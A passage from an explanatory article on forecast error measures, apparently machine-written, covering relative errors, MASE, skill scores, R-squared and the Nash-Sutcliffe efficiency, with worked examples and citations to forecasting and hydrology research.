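Their remedy is to group forecasts by predicted sales rate and compare each group with what is achievable at that rate. The grouping has to use predicted sales because, if an analyst grouped the days by actual sales, the days with unusually high sales would seem to have forecasts that were too low, even if the model were perfect.

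Few real forecasts reach the limit, so the researchers also set grades from "excellent" to "unacceptable" for forecasts with more random error than the Poisson distribution predicts. They chose the thresholds by judgement, so that forecasting the same number for every product would usually rate as "insufficient" on the M5 data. One machine-learning model had a WAPE of 57% in the food department and 66% in the household department, yet its household forecasts received the higher grade.

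They also graded next-day forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, using more than 250 million combinations of product, store and day from October 2023. The WAPE was 37% for fresh food, 58% for food with a long shelf life and 75% for non-food products, but they rated all three groups "excellent" for random error. The researchers work for Blue Yonder, which sells these forecasts to Sainsbury's, so the grades are not independent. The three percentages do follow the pattern the Poisson limit predicts, since fresh products sold about seven times as fast as non-food ones.

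The limit is approximate. At Sainsbury's, customers bought 87.5% of items one at a time, and the purchases of two or more made sales more variable than the Poisson distribution predicts. The distribution doesn't apply to products such as bathroom tiles, which one customer may buy by the hundred. Empty shelves make sales less variable because they limit sales on the days of highest demand, so a forecast can seem to beat the limit.

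The limit also affects how to read improvements. In *ReasonCast*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to adjust sales forecasts for holidays and promotions. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, it lowered the WAPE for holiday-sensitive product categories by 3.29 percentage points, or about 3 units of error per 100 units sold. On M5 data around special events, the gain was 0.47 points. The gains are not directly comparable, because the Alibaba series cover whole categories and the M5 series cover single products, which sell in smaller numbers and leave a larger share of error that no system can remove.

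## Errors relative to a baseline: RAE, RSE, Theil's U and MASE

A slow-moving product can have a WAPE of 60% even when its forecasts are almost as good as possible. Forecasters account for how hard a series is to predict by dividing the model's error by that of a baseline, which is subject to the same random variation. A result below 1 means the model was more accurate than the baseline.

Many measures work this way, and some of them share a name.

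### Two measures called RAE

Armstrong and Collopy proposed the relative absolute error (RAE), which forecasters also call a relative error, in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. It applies to a single forecast and equals the model's absolute error divided by the naive forecast's. In their example, the model forecasts 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the actual value is 115, so the RAE is 5 / 10, or 0.5. The RAE is also the ratio of the two percentage errors, because dividing both errors by the actual value doesn't change the result.

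Machine-learning software uses the same name for a ratio of totals. Its baseline is the mean of the actual values, written ȳ, and the squared version is the relative squared error (RSE):

RAE = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / (|y₁ − ȳ| + … + |yₙ − ȳ|)

RSE = (e₁² + … + eₙ²) / [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)²]

*A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting* (Jadon, Patil and Jadon, 2022) defines both measures this way. It also mistakenly states that the RAE lies between 0 and 1, but any forecast worse than the mean scores above 1.

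Product A's hold-out mean is 100. The absolute differences between the actual values and this mean add up to 60 units, and the squared differences add up to 1,000.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RAE | 60 / 60 = 1.00 | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |
| RSE | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1.00 | 1,040 / 1,000 = 1.04 |

Model 1 scores exactly 1 on both measures because its forecast equals the hold-out mean. Model 2 beats the mean on absolute errors but not on squared errors, because it missed by 32 units on the fifth day. R-squared is one minus the RSE.

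Some papers take the square root and keep the name RSE. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a version by Lai and colleagues (2018) that also pools all the series in a dataset and uses one mean for all. If the series differ in size, this shared mean is such a poor baseline that almost any forecast looks good. Suppose the shop scores Model 1's forecasts for Product A together with its own forecasts for Product B. Each forecast equals its product's hold-out mean, so each product has an RSE of 1 on its own. But the mean of all ten hold-out values is 51 units, which is far from the sales of either product. Against that baseline, the same forecasts have an RSE of 0.04, or 0.20 after the square root.

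Model 1's RAE is 0.97 against the training mean of 98.3, which the forecaster knew in advance. The difference is small here, but it can be large if sales shift between the training and hold-out periods. The hold-out mean also has the lowest squared error of any constant forecast, so a model with an RSE slightly above 1 may still have beaten the best constant forecast available at the time.

### Relative MAE, Theil's U and skill scores

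The relative MAE is the model's MAE divided by a baseline's MAE over the same hold-out days. With the naive forecast as baseline, it equals the cumulative RAE that Armstrong and Collopy defined for forecasts over several horizons.

| Baseline for Product A | Baseline's MAE | Model 1: relative MAE | Model 2: relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, rolling origin (110, 100, 120, 80, 110) | 24 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
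| Naive, fixed origin (110 every day) | 14 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Training mean (98.3 every day) | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Hold-out mean (100 every day) | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The fairest baseline has the same forecast origin as the model. If Model 1 produced all five forecasts on the last training evening, the fairest comparison is with a naive forecast of 110 for every day. Model 1's MAE is 14% lower than that baseline's, but 50% lower than the rolling naive forecast's. The rolling forecast uses newer data but does worse because Product A's sales tend to rise one day and fall the next.

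In every row, Model 2's score is two thirds of Model 1's, because the baseline's MAE cancels when one score is divided by the other. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) likewise notes that the relative MAE ranks models in the same order as the MAE, whichever naive baseline the forecaster uses. This holds for a single series but can fail when forecasters average the ratios of several.

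The economist Henri Theil defined two coefficients, both known as Theil's U. U2, the one that uses a baseline, is the model's RMSE divided by the naive forecast's. The rolling naive forecast has an MSE of 680 on Product A, so U2 is √(200 / 680) = 0.54 for Model 1 and √(208 / 680) = 0.55 for Model 2.

Armstrong and Collopy offered the RAE as an easier-to-explain alternative to Theil's U2. In a 1982 survey of 145 academics and practitioners, only 2% preferred Theil's measure for evaluating forecasting methods. In Armstrong and Collopy's own data, the two measures gave nearly the same rankings of 11 forecasting methods on 90 annual series, with a correlation of 0.996 between the ranking by cumulative RAE and the ranking by U2.

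A skill score is one minus such a ratio, so that higher is better. Forecasters of solar power usually use the RMSE:

skill = 1 − (model's RMSE / baseline's RMSE)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. Against the rolling naive forecast, Model 1's skill is 46% and Model 2's is 45%. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* says that skill scores are easier to compare across studies than raw errors, because comparing with a baseline removes much of the difference between sites and climates.

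The comparison only works if the studies use the same baseline, and solar forecasters have several. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) lists three. Persistence repeats the output from the same time on the previous day. Smart persistence repeats the previous ratio of actual output to cloudless-sky output, which adjusts for the sun's position. Climatology predicts the average output for that month and hour.

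*A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (2022) estimated how much the choice of baseline affects skill scores, holding other features of the studies constant. Skill against plain persistence was 11 to 52 percentage points higher than skill against a mix of smart persistence and climatology. For smart persistence alone, the gap was 9 to 27 points. A forecaster can therefore raise the skill score more by choosing a weak baseline than by improving the model.

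Current benchmarks for general forecasting models also use different baselines. *Chronos-2* (2026), which presents a time-series foundation model, calculates its skill score relative to the seasonal naive forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the last observed value, which is much easier to beat on strongly seasonal data. A skill score of 40% on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to 40% on the other.

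### Averages of single ratios

Armstrong and Collopy's RAE gives one ratio per forecast, which the forecaster then has to combine. With the rolling naive forecast as baseline, the ratios for Product A are:

| Hold-out day | Naive forecast: absolute error | Model 1: ratio | Model 2: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
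| 5 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Mean | | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Median | | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | | 0 | 0.16 |

The mean of the ratios, the mean relative absolute error (MRAE), is unreliable because the divisor is tiny on any day when sales barely change. Suppose Product A had sold 81 units on the fourth day instead of 110. The naive forecast of 80 would have missed by 1 unit and Model 1 by 19, a ratio of 19. Model 1's MAE would rise only from 12 to 13.8, but its MRAE would rise from 0.47 to 4.3.

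More data do not solve this problem. Suppose the naive forecast's errors can take any value, and their probability density near zero is roughly a constant, c. Errors with absolute values between a and b then contribute about 2c × ln(b/a) to the expected value of 1 / |naive error|. Absolute values between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute about 4.6c, those between 0.001 and 0.01 contribute another 4.6c, and each further tenfold reduction adds the same amount, so the expected value is infinite. When sales are counted in whole units, the naive error is sometimes exactly zero, which makes 1 / |naive error| undefined.

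By the same reasoning, the optimal forecast under the MRAE is the naive forecast itself. Any other forecast has an infinite expected score, because the naive error can be close to zero when the model's error is not. Copying the naive forecast gives a ratio of 1 whenever the naive error is not zero.

Because the ratios could become extremely large, Armstrong and Collopy Winsorized them, replacing every ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and every ratio above 10 with 10. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of the ratios for single horizons lay outside these limits. When they summed the errors over all horizons before dividing, only 0.3% of the ratios for annual series and 0.7% of those for quarterly series lay outside them.

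They then combined the ratios with a geometric mean (GMRAE) or a median (MdRAE). The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the ratios, and a logarithm grows so slowly that tiny divisors no longer make the expected value infinite. The GMRAE also ranks models in the same order whichever baseline the forecaster uses, because the baseline's errors contribute the same factor to every model's score.

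However, a single perfect forecast makes the geometric mean zero, as Model 1's does on the first day. The ranking then depends on the lower limit the analyst chooses. Model 2 ranks first with Armstrong and Collopy's limit of 0.01 (0.16 against 0.24 for Model 1), but Model 1 ranks first with a limit of 0.001 (0.153 against 0.161 for Model 2).

How much better one method appears can also depend on whether errors are summarised by the geometric mean, the MAE or the RMSE. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, compare two methods whose errors have the same variance. One method's errors are normal, and the other's follow a distribution with more very small and very large errors. The ratio of their RMSEs is 1 and the ratio of their MAEs is 0.80, but the GMRAE is 0.69 in favour of the second method.

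The size of extreme ratios does not affect the median. Model 2's MdRAE would still be 0.10 if the model had missed by 3,200 units on the fifth day instead of 32. Another option is Percent Better, the share of forecasts that beat the naive forecast. It is 80% for both models, but it does not measure how much better those forecasts are.

Armstrong and Collopy tested how well each measure's rankings of forecasting methods agree between samples of series. Percent Better averaged 0.70, the MdRAE 0.58 and the GMRAE 0.53, all far above the RMSE. But they judged relative errors a poor guide for managers, because cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting it from 10 to 5, however much money each improvement is worth.

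### MASE and RMSSE

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler avoided these problems with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), whose divisor is the naive forecast's average error in the training period. For T training values, this scale is the average size of the change from one value to the next:

Q = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |y_T − y_{T−1}|) / (T − 1)

The score is then:

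MASE = MAE / Q

Product A's training sales were 90, 110, 85, 105, 90 and 110. The absolute changes are 20, 25, 20, 15 and 20 units, so Q is 100 / 5 = 20.

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the squared version of MASE. It divides the MSE by the average squared change in the training period and takes the square root. For Product A, the average squared change is 2,050 / 5 = 410.

| Forecast for Product A | MAE | MASE | RMSE | RMSSE |
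|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 0.60 | 14.14 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 14.42 | 0.71 |
| Naive, rolling origin | 24 | 1.20 | 26.08 | 1.29 |
| Naive, fixed origin | 14 | 0.70 | 17.32 | 0.86 |

The forecaster knows the scaling factor Q before the hold-out period begins, so dividing by it cannot change which forecast is best. The optimal forecast is the median under the MASE and the mean under the RMSSE. This holds even for a single day, where the WAPE would favour a lower forecast.

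The difference between median and mean matters for intermittent demand. The spare part that sells 10 units on one day in ten has an average daily change of 1.8 units and an average squared change of 18. Forecasting zero every day gives a MASE of 0.56, while forecasting the true mean of 1 unit gives 1.00. The RMSSE is better for the mean forecast, at 0.71 compared with 0.75 for zero. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) reports both measures and notes that the MASE favours all-zero forecasts on intermittent data. The M5 competition used the RMSSE.

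Hyndman and Koehler found only the MASE usable on three real series: one from the M3 competition, monthly stock returns for the Walt Disney Corporation, and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. They applied four simple methods to each, including the naive forecast and the historical mean. The lubricant sales and the stock returns contained exact zeros, which made the percentage errors unusable. The M3 series contained successive equal values, so the naive forecast's error was sometimes zero, which made the relative errors unusable. The sMAPE was sometimes negative.

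Hyndman and Koehler chose the series to expose these problems, so the test does not show how often the problems occur. It also does not show that the MASE is better than the relative MAE, which stays finite as long as the naive forecast is wrong at least once in the hold-out period. But the MASE needs only one forecast per series, so they could use it to compare methods at each horizon of the M3 competition separately.

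The constant divisor also helps with significance tests. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the gap between two methods' average scores is larger than chance would explain, and it requires scores with a finite mean and variance. In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) simulated 10,000 comparisons of two equally accurate models. With squared, absolute and scaled errors, the test statistic followed the normal distribution the test assumes. With percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast, its distribution was far from normal.

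### What a MASE below 1 means

MASE divides a model's error by the naive forecast's error in the training period, so a MASE of 1 does not necessarily mean that the model matches the naive forecast in the hold-out period. On Product A, the rolling naive forecast has a MASE of 1.20, so a model with a MASE of 1.1 would have been more accurate. The naive forecast of 110 every day has a MASE of 0.70, so a model with a MASE of 0.9 would have been less accurate than that forecast.

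This happens in current research too. In one group of tests in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), the naive forecast scores 4.37 on a variant of the MASE and the seasonal naive forecast scores 3.92, so a model that scored 3 would be clearly better than both.

Dividing the model's MASE by the baseline's MASE on the same days solves the problem. For a single series, Q cancels and the result is the relative MAE:

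(MAE of model / Q) / (MAE of baseline / Q) = MAE of model / MAE of baseline

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also reports scores divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) does the same, with both scores computed over the same forecast origins and horizons, but calls the ratio "MASE". In that paper, a value below 1 does mean that the model beat the baseline in the hold-out period.

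A model that beats the naive forecast may still be poor. Suppose sales vary randomly around a stable mean with standard deviation σ. The naive forecast's error is the difference between two independent values, so its variance is 2σ², while a forecast of the mean has an error variance of σ². If sales are normally distributed, the mean forecast therefore has a MASE of about 1/√2, or 0.71. A model with a MASE of 0.8 on such a series looks 20% better than the naive forecast but is worse than the mean forecast.

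Seasonal series have a similar problem. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recommends scaling by the seasonal naive forecast, which for monthly data means the average change from the same month a year earlier. Product A's training sales alternate between low and high days, and the average change over two days is only 5 units. Scaling by that change raises Model 1's MASE from 0.6 to 2.4 and Model 2's from 0.4 to 1.6. The models keep their order, but readers can compare these scores with those from another paper only if they know which scale each one used.

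### Forecasts many steps ahead

Q measures the naive forecast's average error one step ahead, but many models forecast weeks or months ahead. On a random walk, the value h steps ahead differs from the last known value by the sum of h independent steps. The variance of that sum is h times the variance of one step, so for normal steps the average absolute error is √h times the one-step average. The naive forecast is the best possible forecast of a random walk, yet its expected MASE is 2 at four steps ahead and averages 2.4 over the first twelve.

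Hewamalage and colleagues add that MASE scores for different horizon lengths are not comparable. Hyndman and Koehler interpret a MASE of 2 as meaning that errors are about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the training period. Another option is to calculate the scale from naive forecasts over the same horizon, but this needs a long history. Product A's six training days include only two pairs of days that are four days apart, and the value does not change within either pair. The scale would therefore be zero, and the scaled error for Model 1's 10-unit miss on the fourth day would be infinite.

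The relative MAE avoids this problem but has the opposite one on series with a trend. Suppose sales rise by 10 units every day and a model always misses by 10. Over five days, a naive forecast with a fixed origin misses by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units, an average of 30, so the model's relative MAE is 0.33. Over thirty days, the naive forecast's MAE is 155, and the model's relative MAE falls to 0.06 although its errors are the same size. Its MASE is 1 in both cases. A straight-line forecast would have no error on this series, so comparing the model with it would show how little the model had achieved.

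### Short, unusual and flat histories

The forecaster estimates the MASE's divisor from limited data. Ebrahim and colleagues measured how much this divisor varied between simulated series of the same type. With 24 months of history and a yearly season, the divisor is an average of only 12 year-over-year changes. For one seasonal process, the divisor's standard deviation was 33% of its mean at that length and fell to 9% with 200 months of history. For another, it stayed between 34% and 44% however long the history.

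If the divisor is a third above its mean for one series and a third below for another, the same errors give a MASE twice as high on the second. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore consider the absolute MASE levels in these cases imprecise. Comparisons between methods on the same series are much less affected because the methods share the same divisor.

In monthly demand data for 412 household and personal care products, Davydenko and Fildes found that products with a small naive error produced extreme scaled errors. They expect this mainly in short series. Such products can dominate an average, much as days with low sales dominate the MAPE.

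A single unusual event in the history has the opposite effect. If a large order had raised Product A's sales on the fourth training day from 105 to 505 units, Q would be 180 instead of 20. Model 1's MASE would fall from 0.60 to 0.07 with no change in its forecasts. A lasting shift in sales can also make the scale misleading, because the changes before the shift may be much larger or smaller than those after it.

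Electricity prices often spike, and researchers who forecast them have argued against the MASE for this reason. *Accuracy Metrics*, from the documentation of the electricity price forecasting library epftoolbox, notes that the MASE is lower when the spikes fall in the training history than when they fall in the hold-out period. It also objects that models trained on histories of different lengths have different scales. On Product A, using only the last four training days would make Q 18.3 and raise Model 1's MASE from 0.60 to 0.65. The documentation recommends the relative MAE instead.

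The second objection is easily answered by calculating the scale once per series and using it for every model. *Hopformer* (2026) does this, using changes over 24 hours for hourly data and over seven days for daily data. The first objection doesn't affect the ranking of models on one series, but it is harder to answer when comparing scores between series.

If the history is flat, Q is zero and the MASE is undefined. *Hopformer* leaves it undefined and averages over the remaining series. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (2021) suggests adding one to the divisor when a model trains on the MASE and some series are almost constant. This keeps the calculation stable but makes the result depend on the units. Model 1 would score 0.57 if the shop counted Product A in single units and 0.27 if it counted in packs of 24.

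The relative MAE has a similar problem, since the naive forecast may make no errors during a short hold-out period. A longer hold-out period makes that less likely and the comparison more reliable.

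## Goodness of fit: R-squared

R-squared (R²) compares a model's squared errors with the squared distances of the actual values from their own mean, ȳ:

R² = 1 − (e₁² + … + eₙ²) / [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)²]

R² = 1 − RSE, where RSE is the relative squared error. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast equal to the mean every day scores 0. R² has no lower limit.

R² compares a forecast with a baseline, the mean of the hold-out values, though the name "goodness of fit" doesn't make this clear. On Product A, Model 1's RSE of 1.00 and Model 2's of 1.04 give R² values of 0 and −0.04. With the rolling naive forecast as the baseline, the same formula gives 0.71 and 0.69. So the forecasts look worthless or good depending on the baseline.

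Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, point out that the divisor in R² is fixed for a given set of data, so R² ranks models in the same order as the MSE and RMSE. It therefore adds nothing to the MSE or RMSE as a way to choose between models on one series. People use R² because it has no units and seems to show whether a score is good.

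### Three quantities with one name

The oldest use of R² is for a regression, in which a statistician fits a line to data by making the squared residuals as small as possible. If the line has an intercept, a constant that moves it up or down, the residuals add up to zero and are uncorrelated with the fitted values. Write ŷ for a fitted value. Each actual value's distance from the mean then splits into two parts:

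y − ȳ = (ŷ − ȳ) + (y − ŷ)

After squaring and adding over all the data, the products of the two parts cancel, which leaves:

total variation = variation of the fitted values + squared residuals

R² is then the share of the total variation that the fitted values account for, so it lies between 0 and 1. A straight line through Product A's six training days has an R² of 0.08. The degree-five polynomial that passes through all six points has an R² of 1, but its R² on the first two hold-out days is about −49,000.

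In a fitted regression with an intercept, R-squared equals the squared correlation between the fitted and actual values, r². For forecasts of new data, the two can be very different. The squared correlation measures only how closely forecasts and actual values follow a straight line, so it can be high even when forecasts fall as actual values rise.

| Forecast for Product A | Squared correlation | Hold-out R² |
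|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (100 every day) | Undefined | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Actual sales plus 30 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Half of actual sales | 1 | −11.75 |
| 200 minus actual sales | 1 | −3 |

The last forecaster predicts low sales on every busy day and high sales on every quiet one, and still has a squared correlation of 1. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a similar example, with 21 actual values from 40 to 60 and forecasts that are always 15 too high. The correlation is 1.00, but the hold-out R² is −5.136.

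An identity connects the two quantities. Let s_f and s_y be the standard deviations of the forecasts and the actual values, and f̄ the mean forecast:

hold-out R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − [(f̄ − ȳ)/s_y]²

The second term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes bias. For Model 2, R² is 0.67 − 0.45 − 0.26 = −0.04. Its forecasts vary 1.5 times as much as sales and are 7.2 units too low on average, both mostly because of the fifth day. The squared correlation, 0.67, is the R² that Model 2 would reach if someone shifted and rescaled its forecasts optimally, which would require knowing the sales.

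Software packages also differ in how they compute R-squared. The RSQ function in Microsoft Excel returns the squared correlation, while r2_score in the machine-learning library scikit-learn returns 1 − RSE. The survey by Jadon and colleagues lists insensitivity to the mean and size of the predictions as a drawback of the RSE. The table shows that this is true of the squared correlation but not of the RSE.

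### Dependence on the spread of the data

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by n gives R² = 1 − MSE / variance of the actual values. The same errors therefore give a higher R² when the actual values are more spread out.

Suppose a product sells 1 unit on the first day, 2 on the second and so on up to 100, and the forecast is always the previous day's sales, starting from zero. Every forecast is 1 unit too low, so the squared errors total 100. The squared distances of sales from their mean total 83,325, so R² is 0.9988. But this is the naive forecast, so its skill relative to that baseline is zero.

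If sales alternate between 100 and 101 for a hundred days, the naive forecast misses by 1 unit each day, so its squared errors total 100. The squared distances of sales from their mean total only 25, so R² is 1 − 100/25 = −3.

The length of the test matters too. For the rising series, the formula for n days simplifies to:

R² = 1 − 12 / (n² − 1)

This gives an R² of 0.50 for five days, 0.88 for ten and 0.9988 for a hundred. If the hundred days are split into twenty stretches of five, R² is only 0.50 on each stretch. A forecast can therefore score far better over a whole period than over any of the stretches that make it up.

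This effect does not require a trend. In a random walk of 1,000 steps, the variance of the values around their mean is, on average, about 167 times the variance of one step, so the naive forecast typically has an R² of about 0.99. Forecasting a share price one day ahead by repeating yesterday's price thus gives an R² of about 0.99.

If the actual values do not vary, the divisor is zero. By default, scikit-learn then returns 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for any others. If a shop sells 5 units every day, forecasts of 6 and 6,000 both score 0.

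### The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology

Hydrologists call the hold-out R² the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), after a 1970 article by Nash and Sutcliffe. Many current papers report it, including *RiverFormer* (2026), which presents a neural network for forecasting river flow. *RiverFormer* notes that errors at high flows strongly influence the score because the errors are squared.

The NSE is popular partly for reasons other than its merits. *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models* (Melsen, Puy and Saltelli, 2024) reports, from a count of publications, that the measure is part of hydrology's research culture and does not appear in neighbouring fields. It describes a lock-in, in which other hydrologists' acceptance of a measure becomes a reason to trust a model. *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology* (Melsen, Puy and colleagues,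 2025) links the measure's spread to the growth of computer modelling after 1970.

The main criticism of NSE is that its baseline, the long-term mean, is a very poor forecast for the many rivers that rise and fall at the same time every year, for example when snow melts. Forecasting each calendar day's flow as its average from other years requires no model of the river, but in high mountains the NSE of such a forecast can exceed 0.8. Guidelines in hydrology rate models by fixed NSE thresholds, so a model can get a good rating because the river's flow is seasonal.

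Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2025), in *High Nash Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance*, examined what such scores hide. They split each river's record into a seasonal part (the average for each calendar day), an interannual part (slow changes, such as an unusually wet summer) and an irregular remainder. The parts are uncorrelated, so the NSE of the whole record is a weighted average:

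NSE = share₁ × NSE₁ + share₂ × NSE₂ + share₃ × NSE₃

Each share is that part's fraction of the total variance. Suppose the season accounts for 80% of a river's variance, irregular changes for 15% and interannual changes for 5%. A model that reproduces the season perfectly, scores 0.5 on the irregular part and scores −1 on the interannual part has an overall NSE of 0.80 + 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.825. Its simulation of year-to-year change is much worse than assuming no change, but this lowers its overall score by only 0.05.

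Ruzzante and colleagues found this pattern in 18 regional and global models, including neural networks and models based on physical processes. NSE was consistently highest in strongly seasonal rivers, where almost all the models were worse at simulating interannual changes. This matters for studies of climate change, which depend on a model's response to slow changes.

*Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) lists better baselines than the long-term mean: the calendar-day average, a forecast based on smoothed rainfall, and a set of simple models that Knoben proposed in 2024. It adds that hydrologists still seldom use any baseline except the mean.

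The most common alternative, the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), scores the three sources of error in the identity above separately before combining them. *RiverFormer* uses this version:

KGE = 1 − √[(1 − r)² + (1 − v)² + (1 − b)²]

Here b is the mean forecast divided by the mean actual value, and v is the relative variability (standard deviation divided by mean) of the forecasts divided by that of the actual values. For Model 2 on Product A, r is 0.82, v is 1.61 and b is 0.93, so the KGE is 0.36. This is not directly comparable with the NSE of −0.04, because forecasting the mean every day gives an NSE of 0 but a KGE of −0.41, if the undefined correlation counts as zero. A slightly negative KGE can therefore still be better than the mean's.

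In 2025 Williams argued that hydrologists should replace the NSE and KGE with the RMSE and MAE, because the NSE and KGE mix up a model's accuracy with the variability of the river. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, replied that the RMSE has the same problem. A simple example supports them. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 3 on a river whose flow has a standard deviation of 10, and an RMSE of 1.5 on a calmer river with a standard deviation of 2. The NSE is 0.91 for the first river and 0.44 for the second, so the model does better on the first river by NSE but on the second by RMSE. Neither measure shows how much of the error a better model could have removed. Clark and colleagues also value the NSE and KGE as a common standard for comparing models.

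Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When are models useful?*, accepts that the NSE has problems but still considers it the best measure of a model's suitability, and proposes extensions that test more of the distribution of flows. *HydroTuring* (2026) points out that a model can score well on any accuracy measure by matching the recorded flow for the wrong physical reasons. The benchmark therefore changes one input at a time and checks whether the model's response conserves mass, energy and momentum.

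The forecast with the best expected NSE can also differ from the mean, because the NSE's divisor depends on the outcome. Suppose flows on the next two days are equally likely to be 9 and 11 (calm) or 20 and 40 (flood). The mean forecast is 14.5 for the first day and 25.5 for the second. The squared deviations of the flows from their two-day mean total 2 in the calm case and 200 in the flood, so the same squared error lowers the NSE a hundred times as much in the calm case. The forecast with the best expected NSE is therefore 9.1 and 11.3, which is almost the same as the calm flows.

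Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) prove in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* that, in general, the optimal forecast is a weighted mean of the possible series, with each series weighted by the inverse of its summed squared distances from its own mean. The difference from the ordinary mean shrinks as records get longer, provided their spread stabilizes, but it shrinks slowly for skewed data. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 series of 100 days from a skewed distribution whose mean differed from day to day. Forecasting each day's average across the series gave an average NSE of −0.23, and the weighted forecast gave 0.04.

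### Out-of-sample R-squared in finance

The hold-out R² compares forecasts with the mean of the hold-out values, which no forecaster knows in advance, and this can lower a score considerably. In Baygin and colleagues' example with actual values from 40 to 60, forecasting the training mean of 45 gives an R² of −0.682.

In 2008 the economists John Campbell and Samuel Thompson avoided this problem in a study of whether anyone can predict stock returns. Their out-of-sample R² replaces the hold-out mean with the average of all returns up to the month before each forecast:

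out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (past mean's total squared error)

With Product A's training mean of 98.3 as a fixed baseline, R-squared is 0.01 for Model 1 and −0.03 for Model 2. Updating the mean every evening, as Campbell and Thompson do, raises these values to 0.12 and 0.09, because the updated mean happened to be a worse forecast on these five days, with a total squared error of 1,137 instead of 1,014.

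Monthly stock returns are almost unpredictable, so R-squared values for forecasts of them are tiny. Campbell and Thompson argued that such values can still be worth a lot to an investor. They considered one who divides money between stocks and a safe asset, and who likes high returns but dislikes variance. Let μ be the average return of stocks above that of the safe asset, σ² the variance of this extra return, and γ the investor's aversion to risk. The best fraction of wealth to hold in stocks is the expected extra return divided by γ times its variance.

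An investor with no forecast always holds μ/(γσ²) in shares and earns μ²/(γσ²) on average. This average return equals S²/γ, where S = μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk.

An investor with a forecast holds more shares when the expected return is high. If the forecast accounts for a share R² of the variance, then the average of the squared expected return is μ² + R²σ², and the variance that remains is (1 − R²)σ². The average extra return becomes:

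(S² + R²) / [γ(1 − R²)]

When R² and the squared Sharpe ratio, S², are both small, using the forecast raises an investor's average excess return by a proportion of about R²/S². The R² therefore has to be judged against S², not against 1. In Campbell and Thompson's monthly data, S² was about 1.2%. A forecast based on the ratio of company earnings to share prices had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%, which raises the average excess return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. For an investor with risk aversion γ = 3, this average rises from 0.40% to 0.55% a month, a gain of about 1.7 percentage points a year.

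About half of that gain only compensates the investor for additional risk. The calculation also assumes that the investor knows exactly how returns depend on the forecast and can trade without costs, so the real benefit would be smaller.

The same formula gives reason to doubt large values of R². With a monthly R² of 10%, the investor's average extra return would be about ten times as high as without the forecast. If a method appears to achieve that, an error in the test is more likely than a real gain of that size.

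### The dispute over R-squared

Chicco and colleagues recommend R² as the standard measure for regression in every scientific field. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong gives a rule against using R² to compare forecasting models, even on hold-out data. Li (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, also rejects r², but the three sources do not all discuss the same quantity.

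Armstrong's first reason is that R² overlooks bias, so a model can have a perfect R² while its forecasts are far from the actual values. This applies to the squared correlation but not to the hold-out R², which falls to −3.5 when forecasts for Product A are always 30 units too high. The second reason is that R² can be zero for perfect forecasts if the data do not vary. The hold-out R² is undefined in that case because its formula gives 0 divided by 0.

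Much of Armstrong's evidence concerns the fit of a regression to its own training data:

- In 1961 Ames and Reiter took economic series of 25 years at random from a book of US statistics and tried to explain each one with two to six others, also chosen at random. They could usually account for more than half of the variance.
- Armstrong ran a similar test on "sales" in 31 countries that actually came from a table of random numbers. After choosing eight of 30 possible explanatory variables and dropping three outliers, the regression had an R² of 0.85, even with an adjustment for the number of variables.
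- In 1945 Milton Friedman fitted a regression with a high R² to data on metal alloys for turbine blades. It predicted that two new alloys would last several hundred hours at high temperature. Both broke in less than four.

These cases are good reasons to ignore R² on training data, but they give little reason to ignore it on a proper hold-out period, where random explanatory variables would be expected to fail. Armstrong also confuses R² with the correlation when he describes Anscombe's quartet, four very different datasets with the same regression line. He gives R² as 0.82, but that is the correlation, and R² is 0.67.

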